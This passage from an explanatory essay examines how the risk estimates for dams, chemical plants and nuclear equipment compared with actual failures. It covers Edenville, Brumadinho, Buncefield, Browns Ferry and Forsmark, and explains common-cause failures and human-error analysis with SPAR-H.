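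The independent forensic team, led by the engineer John France, reported in 2018 that water had got under the chute through cracks and joints and lifted a slab. The concrete was thin above the drains, and parts of the chute rested on weathered rock instead of the sound rock specified in the design. Old project records contained evidence of the poor rock, but inspectors and reviewers had not recognised how serious these weaknesses were in nearly 50 years of inspections and repeated reviews. The team criticised the way the industry used failure mode analysis for complex systems and recommended comparing original designs and construction records with modern practice. A team that relies on summaries of earlier reviews can repeat their mistakes and assign a low probability in its event tree to something that the original drawings would have shown to be likely.

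Edenville Dam in Michigan failed in May 2020 after heavy rain. The flood destroyed much of Sanford Dam downstream and forced about 10,000 people from their homes, though nobody died. Regulators had worried for years that Edenville's spillways were too small and that a flood would overtop it. In 2018 the federal government revoked its licence to generate power, largely for that reason. But when part of the dam collapsed, the lake had not yet reached the top of that section.

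A second forensic team under France concluded in 2022 that the likely cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, wet sand suddenly loses most of its strength and flows. Engineers associated this mainly with mine waste dams and seldom considered it for dams that store water. Reviewers had been right about the spillways, since larger ones would have kept the lake lower. But an analyst using an event tree in which high water is dangerous only when it overtops the dam would have classified this flood as safe.

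### A calculated risk above the owner's limit

Vale, a mining company, had considered liquefaction as a possible cause of dam failure. In January 2019 a tailings dam, which held back mine waste, collapsed at its iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. Reuters reported the following month that, in an internal document from October 2018, Vale had put the dam's chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. Vale had studied 57 dams and placed ten, including this one, in an "attention zone".

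A single collapse does not prove that the estimate of 1 in 5,000 was too low, but there were other reasons to suspect it was. An expert panel that Vale's lawyers commissioned found that the dam was steep, poorly drained and made of loose, brittle tailings, and that much of it was under high stress. Liquefaction had also destroyed another Brazilian tailings dam in 2015, at a mine that Vale partly owned.

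The estimate was still useful because it put the dam above Vale's own limit. Vale had stopped adding tailings and was working on the drainage, but it left a canteen and offices in the path of a possible flood. An external auditor had certified the dam as stable in 2018. A more accurate estimate, or a stricter response to the existing one, might have led to an evacuation.

### Whether anyone has scored the estimates

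No one seems to have published a comparison of site estimates, as a group, with the failures that followed. Dupuis and colleagues note that there is little data to validate the estimates. Researchers have tested geotechnical experts on measurable quantities, such as the height at which an embankment fails, but an expert could estimate those well and still misjudge the chance of a dam failing.

Testing risk estimates as a group should be easier for dams than for reactors. Suppose an agency has 1,000 dams whose site estimates average 10⁻⁴ per year. If the estimates are right, it should expect two failures in 20 years, with less than a 2 percent chance of six or more. If the dams actually fail at the American base rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least six is about 92 percent, so 20 years of records could reveal a fivefold error in the estimates.

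The agency would have to keep each estimate with its date and lower it only when a repair was complete. Otherwise, a dam that failed after years on the waiting list might look like a success for the programme. The agency would also need to decide in advance whether an event like Oroville counts. Outsiders cannot easily run the test, because owners and regulators often keep dam studies confidential for security reasons. Much of the record on Jocassee became public only after Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists filed freedom of information requests.

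## Chemical plants: follow-up studies and repeated analyses

For chemical plants, unlike dams, PRAs have been compared with the accidents that followed. In *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, Taylor (2016), an analyst in Denmark, followed up 92 PRAs that he and his colleagues had produced over 36 years. The chemical industry calls a PRA a quantitative risk assessment, or QRA. The plants had 26 major accidents in 7,134 unit-years of operation, where a unit is a section of a plant that carries out one process. Sixteen of the accidents killed a total of 138 people.

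Taylor gives the accident frequency as 5.3 × 10⁻³ per unit-year, about 10 times what the PRAs predicted. That frequency is wrong, because 26 accidents in 7,134 unit-years is 3.6 × 10⁻³. His figure for fatal accidents, 2.2 × 10⁻³, matches 16 in 7,134. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of units (371 and 449) and of accidents that the PRAs did not predict (five and six).

The slip leaves the size of the gap uncertain. The plants had about 7 times as many accidents as predicted if the prediction was a tenth of the printed frequency, or 10 times as many if it was a tenth of the correct one. The PRAs therefore implied about three or four accidents, and if they were right, the chance of 26 or more was less than 1 in a trillion.

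However, Taylor may have compared predictions of one quantity with observations of another. He labels his frequencies "location specific human risk", which normally means the chance per year that an accident kills a person who stays at a given spot. That chance is lower than the accident frequency, because many accidents would miss the spot. If the PRAs predicted this chance, the comparison makes them look worse than they were. Taylor was also judging his own work, including which accidents his PRAs had predicted, and an outsider might have classified some accidents differently.

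Taylor puts the historical frequency of major accidents in Europe and the United States between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per unit-year. The PRAs' predictions fall within that range, so an analyst using the industry average would have reached roughly the same estimates. These plants had major accidents more often than that. Their owners may have commissioned PRAs because the plants were dangerous, or Taylor's regular follow-up may have found accidents missing from public records.

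### Accidents that followed ignored advice

The PRAs had predicted most of the 26 accidents and recommended measures against them. Managers usually put these measures off, by asking for further study or waiting for the next long shutdown, until everyone had forgotten the problem. The one explicit refusal was on a gas platform, where managers rejected a work permit system because there was no room for a permit office. Six years later, contractors failed to isolate a vessel before maintenance, and the resulting explosion destroyed the platform and killed 11 people.

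When Taylor subtracts the accidents that followed unimplemented recommendations, the frequency falls to 7 × 10⁻⁴ per unit-year, less than twice the prediction. The PRAs are still poor forecasts of actual risk, because that risk includes the chance that managers ignore a PRA's recommendations. A town deciding whether to allow houses beside a plant needs an accident frequency that takes this chance into account.

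The subtraction would be fairer if the predictions assumed that managers would carry out every recommendation. The comparison would then test whether improved plants were as safe as predicted. But Taylor would also have to remove the unit-years of unimproved plants, and he still divides by all 7,134. If half of those unit-years came from unimproved plants, the frequency for the improved plants would be 1.4 × 10⁻³, roughly three times the prediction.

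The remaining accidents are a bigger problem. A frequency of 7 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to five accidents, and five is also one of the two counts Taylor gives for accidents the PRAs failed to predict. Those unpredicted accidents included a hydrogen explosion in a diesel tank and a runaway reaction that nobody has reproduced. If the two sets of five are the same, Taylor compared the predicted frequency of accidents that were in the PRAs with the actual frequency of accidents that were not, so any agreement would be a coincidence.

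The plants that Taylor analysed after 1994 offer a cleaner test because their managers accepted every recommendation, though some recommendations took years to carry out. He gives their accident frequency as 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per unit-year, close to the prediction. But a single accident in 3,000 unit-years would produce that figure. Even if the true frequency were four times as high, there would be a 9 percent chance of one accident or none in that many unit-years.

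Taylor gives stronger evidence that the PRAs were useful than that their numerical estimates were accurate. One PRA recommended a shelter where employees queued for transport. Five years later, a chlorine cloud crossed the area but injured nobody, because everyone waiting was in the shelter. Another plant had a major accident in each of its first seven years and one more shortly after its PRA, which had predicted it. The plant then ran for 30 years without a major accident. At the old rate of one a year, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 10 trillion, so the plant must have become safer. Taylor credits a large effort to improve safety management, which the PRA had prompted.

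### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Different analysts can also carry out a PRA of the same plant, and comparing their answers shows how much the result depends on who does the work.

From 1998 to 2001, the European Commission supported an exercise of this kind called ASSURANCE. Seven teams from research institutes, a regulator, a university and a consultancy analysed a real ammonia store, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and trucks. All seven teams had the same documents and joined the same site visit. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

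Six teams estimated frequencies for a common list of events, and the seventh counted safety barriers instead. Five teams estimated how often one 10-inch pipe would rupture, and their figures ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a 20,000-fold range. The basic calculation multiplied the length of the pipe by a failure rate per metre and by the fraction of the year that the pipe was in use. The table lists the inputs of four teams.

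| Team | Pipe length | Time in use | Failures per metre per year | Rupture frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 m | 20 hours a year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 800 m | All year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 900 m | All year | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10 m | 8,000 hours a year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, plus damage from outside | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The failure rates per metre differ by little more than a factor of two. Team 4's estimate is so low mainly because the team assumed 20 hours of use a year, which divides the result by about 440. Team 3 had the shortest pipe but the highest frequency, because it also counted impacts from outside, which made up nearly all of its estimate.

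Much of this disagreement was about facts that an analyst could have measured on site or looked up in the plant's records. Lauridsen and colleagues accept that some of it came from the exercise itself, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff and the descriptions of the events were ambiguous. They therefore asked the teams to recalculate using the same pipe length (10 metres each), the same hours of use (8,000 a year for most pipes) and the same number of deliveries.

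| Event | First estimates per year | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
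| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

The estimates for the pipe now agreed within a factor of 6, only partly because the teams were using the same facts. Team 3 had used 10 metres and 8,000 hours from the start, yet its estimate fell almost ninetyfold, so it must also have lowered its figure for outside damage.

For the truck's unloading arm, Team 3 counted four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving off while connected, a defective joint and a faulty connection. It had data only for the first and guessed the other three, which made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the remaining estimates agree much better. But the other teams may have been too optimistic, since drivers sometimes pull away with the hose attached.

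The range for the truck's tank actually widened. One team's figure rose more than 600-fold, and Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain why.

### Rankings and safety distances

The six teams agreed much better on which events were most and least likely. Four of them ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as most likely in the first round, and all six did once they shared assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six originally ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely, although one team gave the 10-inch pipe an even lower figure. The seventh team, which had counted how many independent failures each event would need but not estimated how likely each failure was, ranked the truck's tank among the most likely to fail.

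Planners need absolute numbers as well as a ranking. Some countries restrict building wherever the yearly chance of death for someone who is always present exceeds a limit. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the average radius of the restricted area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, depending on the team. For a limit of 1 in a million, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. The twofold difference at this stricter limit is far smaller than the differences in frequency, but it could still affect whether a school can be built.

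The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would travel. One team estimated that if a ship's tank broke open, the ammonia would be deadly up to 65 metres away, while two others estimated 10 kilometres. The teams knew little about spills onto water, and their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent.

### Earlier and later comparisons

ASSURANCE followed a European exercise of 1988 to 1990, in which 11 teams took part. That exercise also studied an ammonia store, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the earlier results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not analyse the causes in enough detail. ASSURANCE therefore had separate stages, with a workshop between them to clear up misunderstandings. It explained the disagreement much better, but after ten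 more years of practice, analysts' results still did not agree closely.

Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, had regulators from central and eastern Europe review an existing PRA of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. The regulators' opinions varied no less than the results of the earlier exercises, even though they did not have to start from nothing.

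The regulators mostly agreed that the frequency of the worst accident, the rupture of a sulphur dioxide tank wagon, should be about 100 times higher. The consultant who had supplied the frequencies replied that many of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and that existing data probably could not support them. The regulators had no reliable database to settle the matter. They also paid little attention to how quickly staff would stop a leak, although the result turned out to be more sensitive to this than to other inputs they had debated at length.

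Hydrogen has a shorter industrial record as a fuel, and analysts disagree about more basic questions. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues compared risk assessments by nine organisations of an imaginary hydrogen filling station. One organisation put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, while another put every scenario in the green zone. Part of the difference came from how the organisations had drawn the zones, but their estimates of the chance that leaking hydrogen would not ignite also ranged from 0 to 85 percent.

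In a second stage, several of the teams modelled the same leak inside the compressor building. Their estimates of how fast the gas escaped agreed to within a factor of two, but their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, probably because they assumed different wall strengths.

Only two teams calculated the overall risk to people nearby, and both found it relatively high. Ham and colleagues think a likely reason is that the teams' models were unsuited to hydrogen, which rises quickly. If so, the two teams agreed partly because they made the same error.

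Unlike estimates of tank ruptures, predictions of how gas spreads can be checked against experiments. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) describes a test in which 21 teams modelled ammonia releases that researchers had measured in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, the predicted peak concentrations spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Teams that used the same model usually got different answers. Given appropriate inputs, though, most models met the usual standards of accuracy, and no type of model was clearly best. This part of a PRA can therefore be reasonably accurate when skilled modellers do it, but the choice of software doesn't guarantee accuracy.

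### Generic failure frequencies

No single plant has had enough pipe ruptures to calculate a rate, so most teams in these exercises relied on generic failure frequencies, which are standard rates for a type of equipment, such as ruptures per metre of pipe per year. In the simplest method, an analyst counts the equipment, multiplies by the rates and adds up the results, without considering what would cause each failure. The method therefore assumes that a given type of part is equally likely to fail in any plant.

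Many of the rates are old or come from other industries. The ASSURANCE teams' sources included the 1978 Canvey Island study, a 1982 study of six sites near Rotterdam, handbooks of nuclear and offshore equipment, and a 1974 British survey of pressure-vessel defects written with nuclear reactors in mind. Several teams started from the same rate for the rupture of a pressurised tank, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. That is one expected failure in 2 million tank-years, so the figure is hard to check. The teams' agreement on it is not independent support, because they started from the same number.

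Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, blame the shortage of good data partly on companies, which fear publicity and legal trouble if they share their failures. Existing records often describe the conditions of failure badly. Dutch authorities nonetheless use failure rates when planning what to allow near hazardous sites. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) reviewed the history of the Dutch figures to judge how credible they were.

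Studies of plants that handle new fuels still borrow data from other industries. The OECD describes one such study, of a hydrogen plant. It used hydrogen data for parts such as compressors, hoses and valves, and took the rest of its data from the offshore oil industry.

Ordinary leaks are common enough to count. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, British regulators began recording offshore leaks together with the amount of equipment in use, which lets analysts calculate a leak rate. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Safety in numbers* gives a total of 4,656 incidents by the end of 2015. In Norway, Fossan and Sæbø tuned a model to produce the same number of offshore leaks as operators had recorded from 2006 to 2017, so the model can only be tested against leaks after 2017.

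Counting equipment also tends to produce poor advice. Taylor reviewed 16 recent commercial PRAs, each 100 to 400 pages long, and found that some had less than a page of recommendations. The most common recommendations were to employ fewer people and to fit fewer flanges, the joints between pipes. When he reran his own 92 PRAs with a standard method that considered only holes in equipment, it gave about 4 recommendations per unit. A fuller method that also considered causes gave 18 per unit, about half of them practical.

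A decade later, *Probabilistic models delivered by SAFEN and HICON* (Fossan, 2026) made the same complaint about advice to remove valves and flanges, and said that the "classical modelling principle does not work". SAFEN, a Norwegian-led project on hydrogen and ammonia, instead models specific ways a leak can start, such as overfilling a tank or installing a fitting badly. Its equation also allows that doubling the number of similar parts may not double the leaks.

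Fossan reports that the new model reproduced both the frequency and the causes of past leaks at an ammonia manufacturer, using data set aside for validation. This compares the model with the actual record, but only for leaks, not disasters. Fossan also found that valve counts and equipment sizes were enough to reproduce the total for the oil and gas industry, so the older approach may fail mainly at individual plants. Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB) has added a brief account of the new models to its *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances*.

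### The explosion at Buncefield

Better failure rates would not have corrected the main error in assessing the risk at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed because its level gauge had stuck and a separate switch meant to stop the filling failed. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The vapour spread beyond the site and exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, but the offices next door would have been full on a working day.

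Safety assessments of such depots had treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst credible accident. Experts believed that petrol vapour in the open would burn without producing much pressure. The official investigation found that a method then in use would have predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open areas nearby, but the damage indicated 700 to 1,000 millibars. Later research suggested that trees and bushes along the edge of the site had sped up the flame. Pasman and Rogers write that specialists now understand that a large flammable cloud can detonate under certain conditions.

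An analyst who estimated the frequency of the overflow correctly could still have greatly underestimated the danger to the offices, because the event tree would have had no branch for a powerful explosion. Having seven teams repeat the analysis would probably not have helped, since they would all have held the same belief about petrol vapour.

Past accidents were a better guide. Overfilled fuel tanks had already caused vapour cloud explosions at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985. Taylor recommends checking every PRA against case histories, and his group has built a database of about 1,000 accidents for this purpose. Such a search before 2005 could have found the Newark and Naples explosions.

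## Equipment data and failures that share a cause

Pumps, valves and circuit boards fail often enough for engineers to check a predicted failure rate within a few years. These checks test the numbers that analysts put into fault trees, before the analysts multiply them together.

*Quantitative Assessments of System Reliability* (Green, 1972) gives typical fault rates for British nuclear equipment, from 0.0002 faults a year for a nut and bolt to 8.8 for a diesel engine. If the failure of any one part stops a device, and the parts fail independently, the device's failure rate is the sum of its parts' rates.

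For standby equipment, an analyst needs the probability that it is broken when it is needed. A fault that stays hidden until the next test lasts, on average, half the interval between tests. Green gives a rate of 0.14 faults a year for a pressure switch. If every fault stayed hidden until the next test, a switch tested once a year would be out of action about 7 percent of the time, and one tested monthly about 0.6 percent.

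### Predictions and field records

Since the 1960s, engineers have used MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook, to predict the reliability of electronics. It gives a base failure rate for each type of part, which the engineer multiplies by factors for temperature, quality and environment. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) collects comparisons of predictions from this and similar handbooks with what happened in use.

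For 14 products, mostly aircraft and computer electronics, the measured time between failures ranged from about half the prediction to 12 times as long. Twelve of the 14 did better than predicted, so most of these predictions were too pessimistic, typically by a factor of about four. (The paper's text contradicts its own table on five computer parts, but seven of the other nine products also did better than predicted.)

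Defence equipment was much less reliable than predicted. In a US Army survey of systems from across the Department of Defense, the predictions were too optimistic by factors of 1.2 to 218. In 1987 the Army also tested radios from nine vendors. Six failed more often than predicted and three less often. Two vendors had both predicted 2,000 hours between failures, but one radio averaged 624 hours and the other 51. The predictions were slightly better at ranking the radios, since the one with the highest prediction was the second most reliable, but with only nine radios that could be luck.

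The predictions were probably pessimistic because the handbook's data was old. Electronic parts had improved faster than the handbook was updated. When engineers extended one of its formulas to a newer memory chip, they calculated an average of 13 seconds between failures.

The optimistic predictions have a different explanation. In two surveys, failed parts caused only 22 percent and 16 percent of the failures in electronic systems. Other causes included design, manufacturing and software. Even a perfect prediction of part failures alone would therefore understate the total by a factor of roughly five. The contractors who made the original predictions for the defence systems also had an interest in favourable figures.

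Peter and colleagues favour a rival method based on how parts physically wear out, and critics may tend to collect the worst cases. The Army no longer allows the handbook in its requests for bids, but 80 percent of respondents to a 2008 survey still used it. The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates* (2025), written for spacecraft parts, still compares the handbook with modernised predictions.

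Reactor PRAs mostly avoid this problem because analysts can use the service records of similar pumps and valves. Predictions for mechanical parts can also be accurate. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021) predicted the failure rates of three valves, taking into account the fluid, the use and the safety culture at each site. All three predictions fell within the 70 percent confidence interval from the field records. Three valves are a small sample, though, and one author works for a reliability consultancy.

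The Oak Ridge study of the 1970s found that many of WASH-1400's inputs were within a factor of 10 of the values seen in operating experience. An analyst can make a much larger error by multiplying accurate component failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

### Why a third pump may barely help

Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails 1 time in 100. As with the invented plant's generators, suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops every pump, such as a wrong setting that the same technician made on all of them. This is a common-cause failure, and engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. For n pumps that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

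βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. For two pumps, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
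| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

An analyst who ignored shared causes would underestimate the chance of all the pumps failing by a factor of 11 for two pumps and 100,000 for four. Adding a third pump to the first two reduces that chance by only 7 percent. Halving the fraction of failures that share a cause, for example by putting the two pumps in separate rooms, would reduce it by 45 percent.

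If some shared causes stop only two pumps, the model overestimates the chance that the third also fails. The chance that all three fail is about 1 in 2,000 if half the causes that stop any given pair would leave the third running. More detailed models have a separate parameter for each such possibility, and each parameter must be estimated from data.

Engineers can also reduce the fraction of failures that share a cause by using different designs for equipment that does the same job. This doesn't guarantee that failures will be independent, since even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

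### Estimating the shared fraction

The simplest estimate of β is the fraction of failures that had a shared cause. Suppose a plant's records contain 50 pump failures, and on two occasions a shared cause stopped both pumps. Those two occasions account for 4 of the 50 failures, so the estimate is 8 percent.

Two events are very little evidence for estimating β. The 90 percent confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.4 to 6.3, which puts β between 1.4 and 25 percent. For pumps that fail 1 time in 100, the chance of losing both is then between 1 in 4,200 and 1 in 390. That is an elevenfold range, even though the failure rate of a single pump is known fairly well.

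Regulators pool their records of common-cause failures to have more events to study. *Erfarenheter från International CCF Data Exchange-projektet ICDE* (2008), by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, describes one international project that collects records of such failures in equipment such as diesel generators and valves. Using pooled data requires more judgement. An analyst has to decide whether a failure at a foreign plant could happen at the plant being assessed, and often gives it a partial weight, such as one half. The analyst must also decide how to count a case in which one pump failed and its twin was only damaged.

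A pooled fraction is an average over the causes already seen. Analysts can use it to allow for an unknown link of ordinary strength between failures, but not to find the link. On the Space Shuttle, the cold that stiffened one O-ring in a booster joint also stiffened its backup. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were looking for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. One of them held a candle to a gap to see whether the flame moved, and the foam sealant caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Reactor 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The operators kept the core covered by lowering the reactor's pressure and using pumps that normally did other jobs.

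The cooling systems at Browns Ferry were supposed to back each other up, but their cables ran close together. A fault tree that followed only the flow of water and electricity would have shown the systems as largely separate. An analyst would have had to know which rooms the cables passed through to find the link. WASH-1400 did not include fires in its main estimate. The final version of the report, published later in 1975 than the Browns Ferry fire, used that fire to estimate separately that fires would cause about 1 core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, roughly a fifth of the total from all other causes. Analysts now trace cables room by room to work out what a fire in each room would disable.

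### The power failure at Forsmark

Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, had four emergency power systems, and any two were enough. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply to keep the instruments and controls running without interruption.

On 25 July 2006, workers for the grid company opened a switch under load outside the Forsmark plant in Sweden and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment should have isolated the fault within a tenth of a second but didn't react. According to *Zum Zwischenfall vom 25. Juli 2006 im Kernkraftwerk Forsmark 1 (Schweden)* (2007), a review by the Swiss nuclear safety commission (KSA), the voltage at the plant's generators fell to about 60 percent of normal, then jumped to about 120 percent when the generators disconnected from the grid.

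The surge spread into the emergency systems and tripped the battery-backed supply in two of the four. The diesels in those two systems started but could not deliver power, because their speed controls depended on that supply. The operators lost many of their displays and restored full power by hand after 22 minutes.

The other two systems kept the core cool throughout. KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, thinks they survived because small differences in their circuits exposed them to a weaker surge. If so, nothing in the design ensured that only two systems would fail.

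KSU reports that the plant's owner and the regulator jointly assessed the event and found that the operators would have had time to connect another supply even if all four systems had failed. A meltdown would have been very probable only if they had failed to act for eight hours. If the reserve power line had also been dead and no diesel had worked, they would have had 40 to 60 minutes. The official event report, which the Laka Foundation reproduces, raised the severity rating from 1 to 2 on the international seven-level scale because of the common-cause failure.

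The weakness dated from a modernisation. *Der Störfall vom 25. Juli 2006 im schwedischen Kernkraftwerk Forsmark 1* (2007), a report by the Swiss regulator HSK, says the plant replaced rotating machines with the battery-backed electronic units in 1993 and 1994. According to KSU, the old machines withstood electrical disturbances better, and the designers' safety analysis had not assumed such high voltage peaks. Routine tests of the diesels at normal voltage would not have exposed the problem.

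A second error kept the plant's reserve line from supplying power. In 2005 the plant had installed protective devices that should have disconnected the slowing generators and brought in the reserve line automatically. They didn't work because of a wiring mistake that the tests after installation had not revealed. A backup gas turbine also failed to start automatically. KSA reports that nobody had tested the automatic start as planned since the turbine was built.

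Forsmark had a PRA at the time, which Knochenhauer and Spanier (2003) had reviewed for the regulator in *SKI:s granskning av Forsmark 1 och 2 PSA-2000 inom ASAR 2000*. KSA expects that a PRA would put the frequency of the 2006 sequence well below the real one, because PRAs generally assume that the plant behaves as designed and leave out unknown design weaknesses and wiring errors. This judgement is about the method and doesn't establish which links were in Forsmark's own model. A fault tree could have included the diesels' need for battery-backed power, which was an ordinary dependency, but the effect of the surge was much harder to foresee.

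Adding a beta factor for the diesels would not have been enough, because the disturbance that cut the plant off from the grid also disabled the backups. In the invented plant at the start, emergency power fails in 0.4 percent of losses of outside power. If 1 loss in 50 came with a surge that stopped both generators, that figure would rise to 2.4 percent and the core damage frequency sixfold.

Such a link may exist at some plants but not others. HSK checked the Swiss reactors and concluded that the same sequence could not happen there, because their emergency power systems and surge protection were different. The Swedish regulator kept Forsmark 2 and two reactors at Oskarshamn shut because they had partly similar equipment. According to the European Nuclear Society, the improvements at Forsmark included making the battery-backed network withstand severe disturbances and securing the power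 supply to the diesels.

### Perrow's argument and a reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents of this kind inevitable, and he called such accidents "normal". As Benjamin and colleagues summarise his argument, a single part often serves several functions, and parts of different systems often sit close together, so a failure can spread from one system to another in a way the designers never anticipated. If the systems are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next, operators cannot understand what is happening in time to stop it.

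Browns Ferry and Forsmark support the first half of Perrow's argument. At Browns Ferry the fire spread among neighbouring cables, and at Forsmark one power supply served the instruments, the displays and the diesels. But Forsmark was not tightly coupled in his sense. Swedish reactors are designed so that operators don't have to act in the first 30 minutes, which gave the staff time to work out what had failed.

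Perrow's argument also gives no accident frequency, which a regulator needs to know. An accident that is inevitable in the long run could happen once in fifty years or once in a million.

Benjamin and colleagues, who work on PRA for NASA, accept much of the criticism. They write that PRA is good at following the dependencies in its model but typically ineffective at finding complex interactions that have little to do with how the system is meant to work. To address this, they recommend the safety margin they argued for after studying the Shuttle, and they also look to other technologies to judge how large it should be.

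The worldwide reactor accident rate is four times WASH-1400's estimate. It is ten times the estimate if only the first 4,000 reactor-years are counted, which include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but ending the count around the time of an accident exaggerates the rate.

They also use data on equipment failures. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydraulic and mechanical devices, and up to 6 times for Army systems such as helicopters and radar. After allowing a factor of 2 for better technology, they attribute the remaining factors of 6 and 3 to risks that were unknown or underrated at first. But early failures also include ordinary manufacturing defects, so these factors don't measure how often hidden interactions cause accidents. A margin could correct the total risk estimate on average, but engineers would still have to find these interactions to remove them.

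Some of those links are easier to find than Perrow's argument suggests. According to KSA, an internal review at Forsmark found that about half of the fault reports written at reactor 1 in 2005 pointed to shortcomings that contributed to the 2006 event, and that acting promptly on those reports could have prevented the event or made it less serious. SKI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) reports that Sweden's regulator, which had previously judged the plant's safety work positively, reconsidered that view and placed Forsmark under special supervision.

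## Human error and management decisions

The operators at Forsmark restored power by hand. Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how likely a crew is to fail at a task like that. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports estimates that human error causes up to 50 percent of system failures at full power and up to 70 percent during shutdown. A large share does not show that PRAs are too optimistic, because they could still include human errors at the right rate.

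### From a task to a probability

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is one of the simpler methods. The analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do), action, or both. The online guide *SPAR-H* gives base error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including stress, training and the time available, and multiplies the base rate by a number for each. Boring and Blackman write that the multipliers typically stand for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some good conditions lower the probability of error.

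Suppose the steam pump in the invented plant doesn't start automatically and an operator has to start it by hand. The operator is under high stress and has had little training for this, but has plenty of time to work out the problem.

| Part of the task | Base rate | Stress | Training | Time | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.01 | × 2 | × 10 | × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Action | 0.001 | × 2 | × 3 | × 1 | 0.006 |

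The total is 0.026, or about 1 in 38. Most of the inputs are ratings that another analyst could reasonably change. Rating the time for diagnosis as adequate instead of generous would change that multiplier from 0.1 to 1 and raise the total eightfold, to 0.206.

The analyst must also account for dependence, which the NRC (2025) describes as the effect of one failed human action on later ones. Suppose a crew that fails to start the steam pump can still connect a portable pump, a task with the same error probability, p = 0.026, when considered alone. A crew that has misunderstood the situation once may well misunderstand it again. The older method THERP, the source of most SPAR-H multipliers, has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula.

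| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | In this example | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.026 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.075 | 1 in 510 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.17 | 1 in 230 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 | 1 in 75 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 38 |

The choice of dependence level can change the estimate almost fortyfold. Even low dependence means at least a 1 in 20 chance of a second error, however easy the second task is. Under NRC guidance, analysts check the result against a minimum value as a last step.

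### Fourteen crews in a simulator

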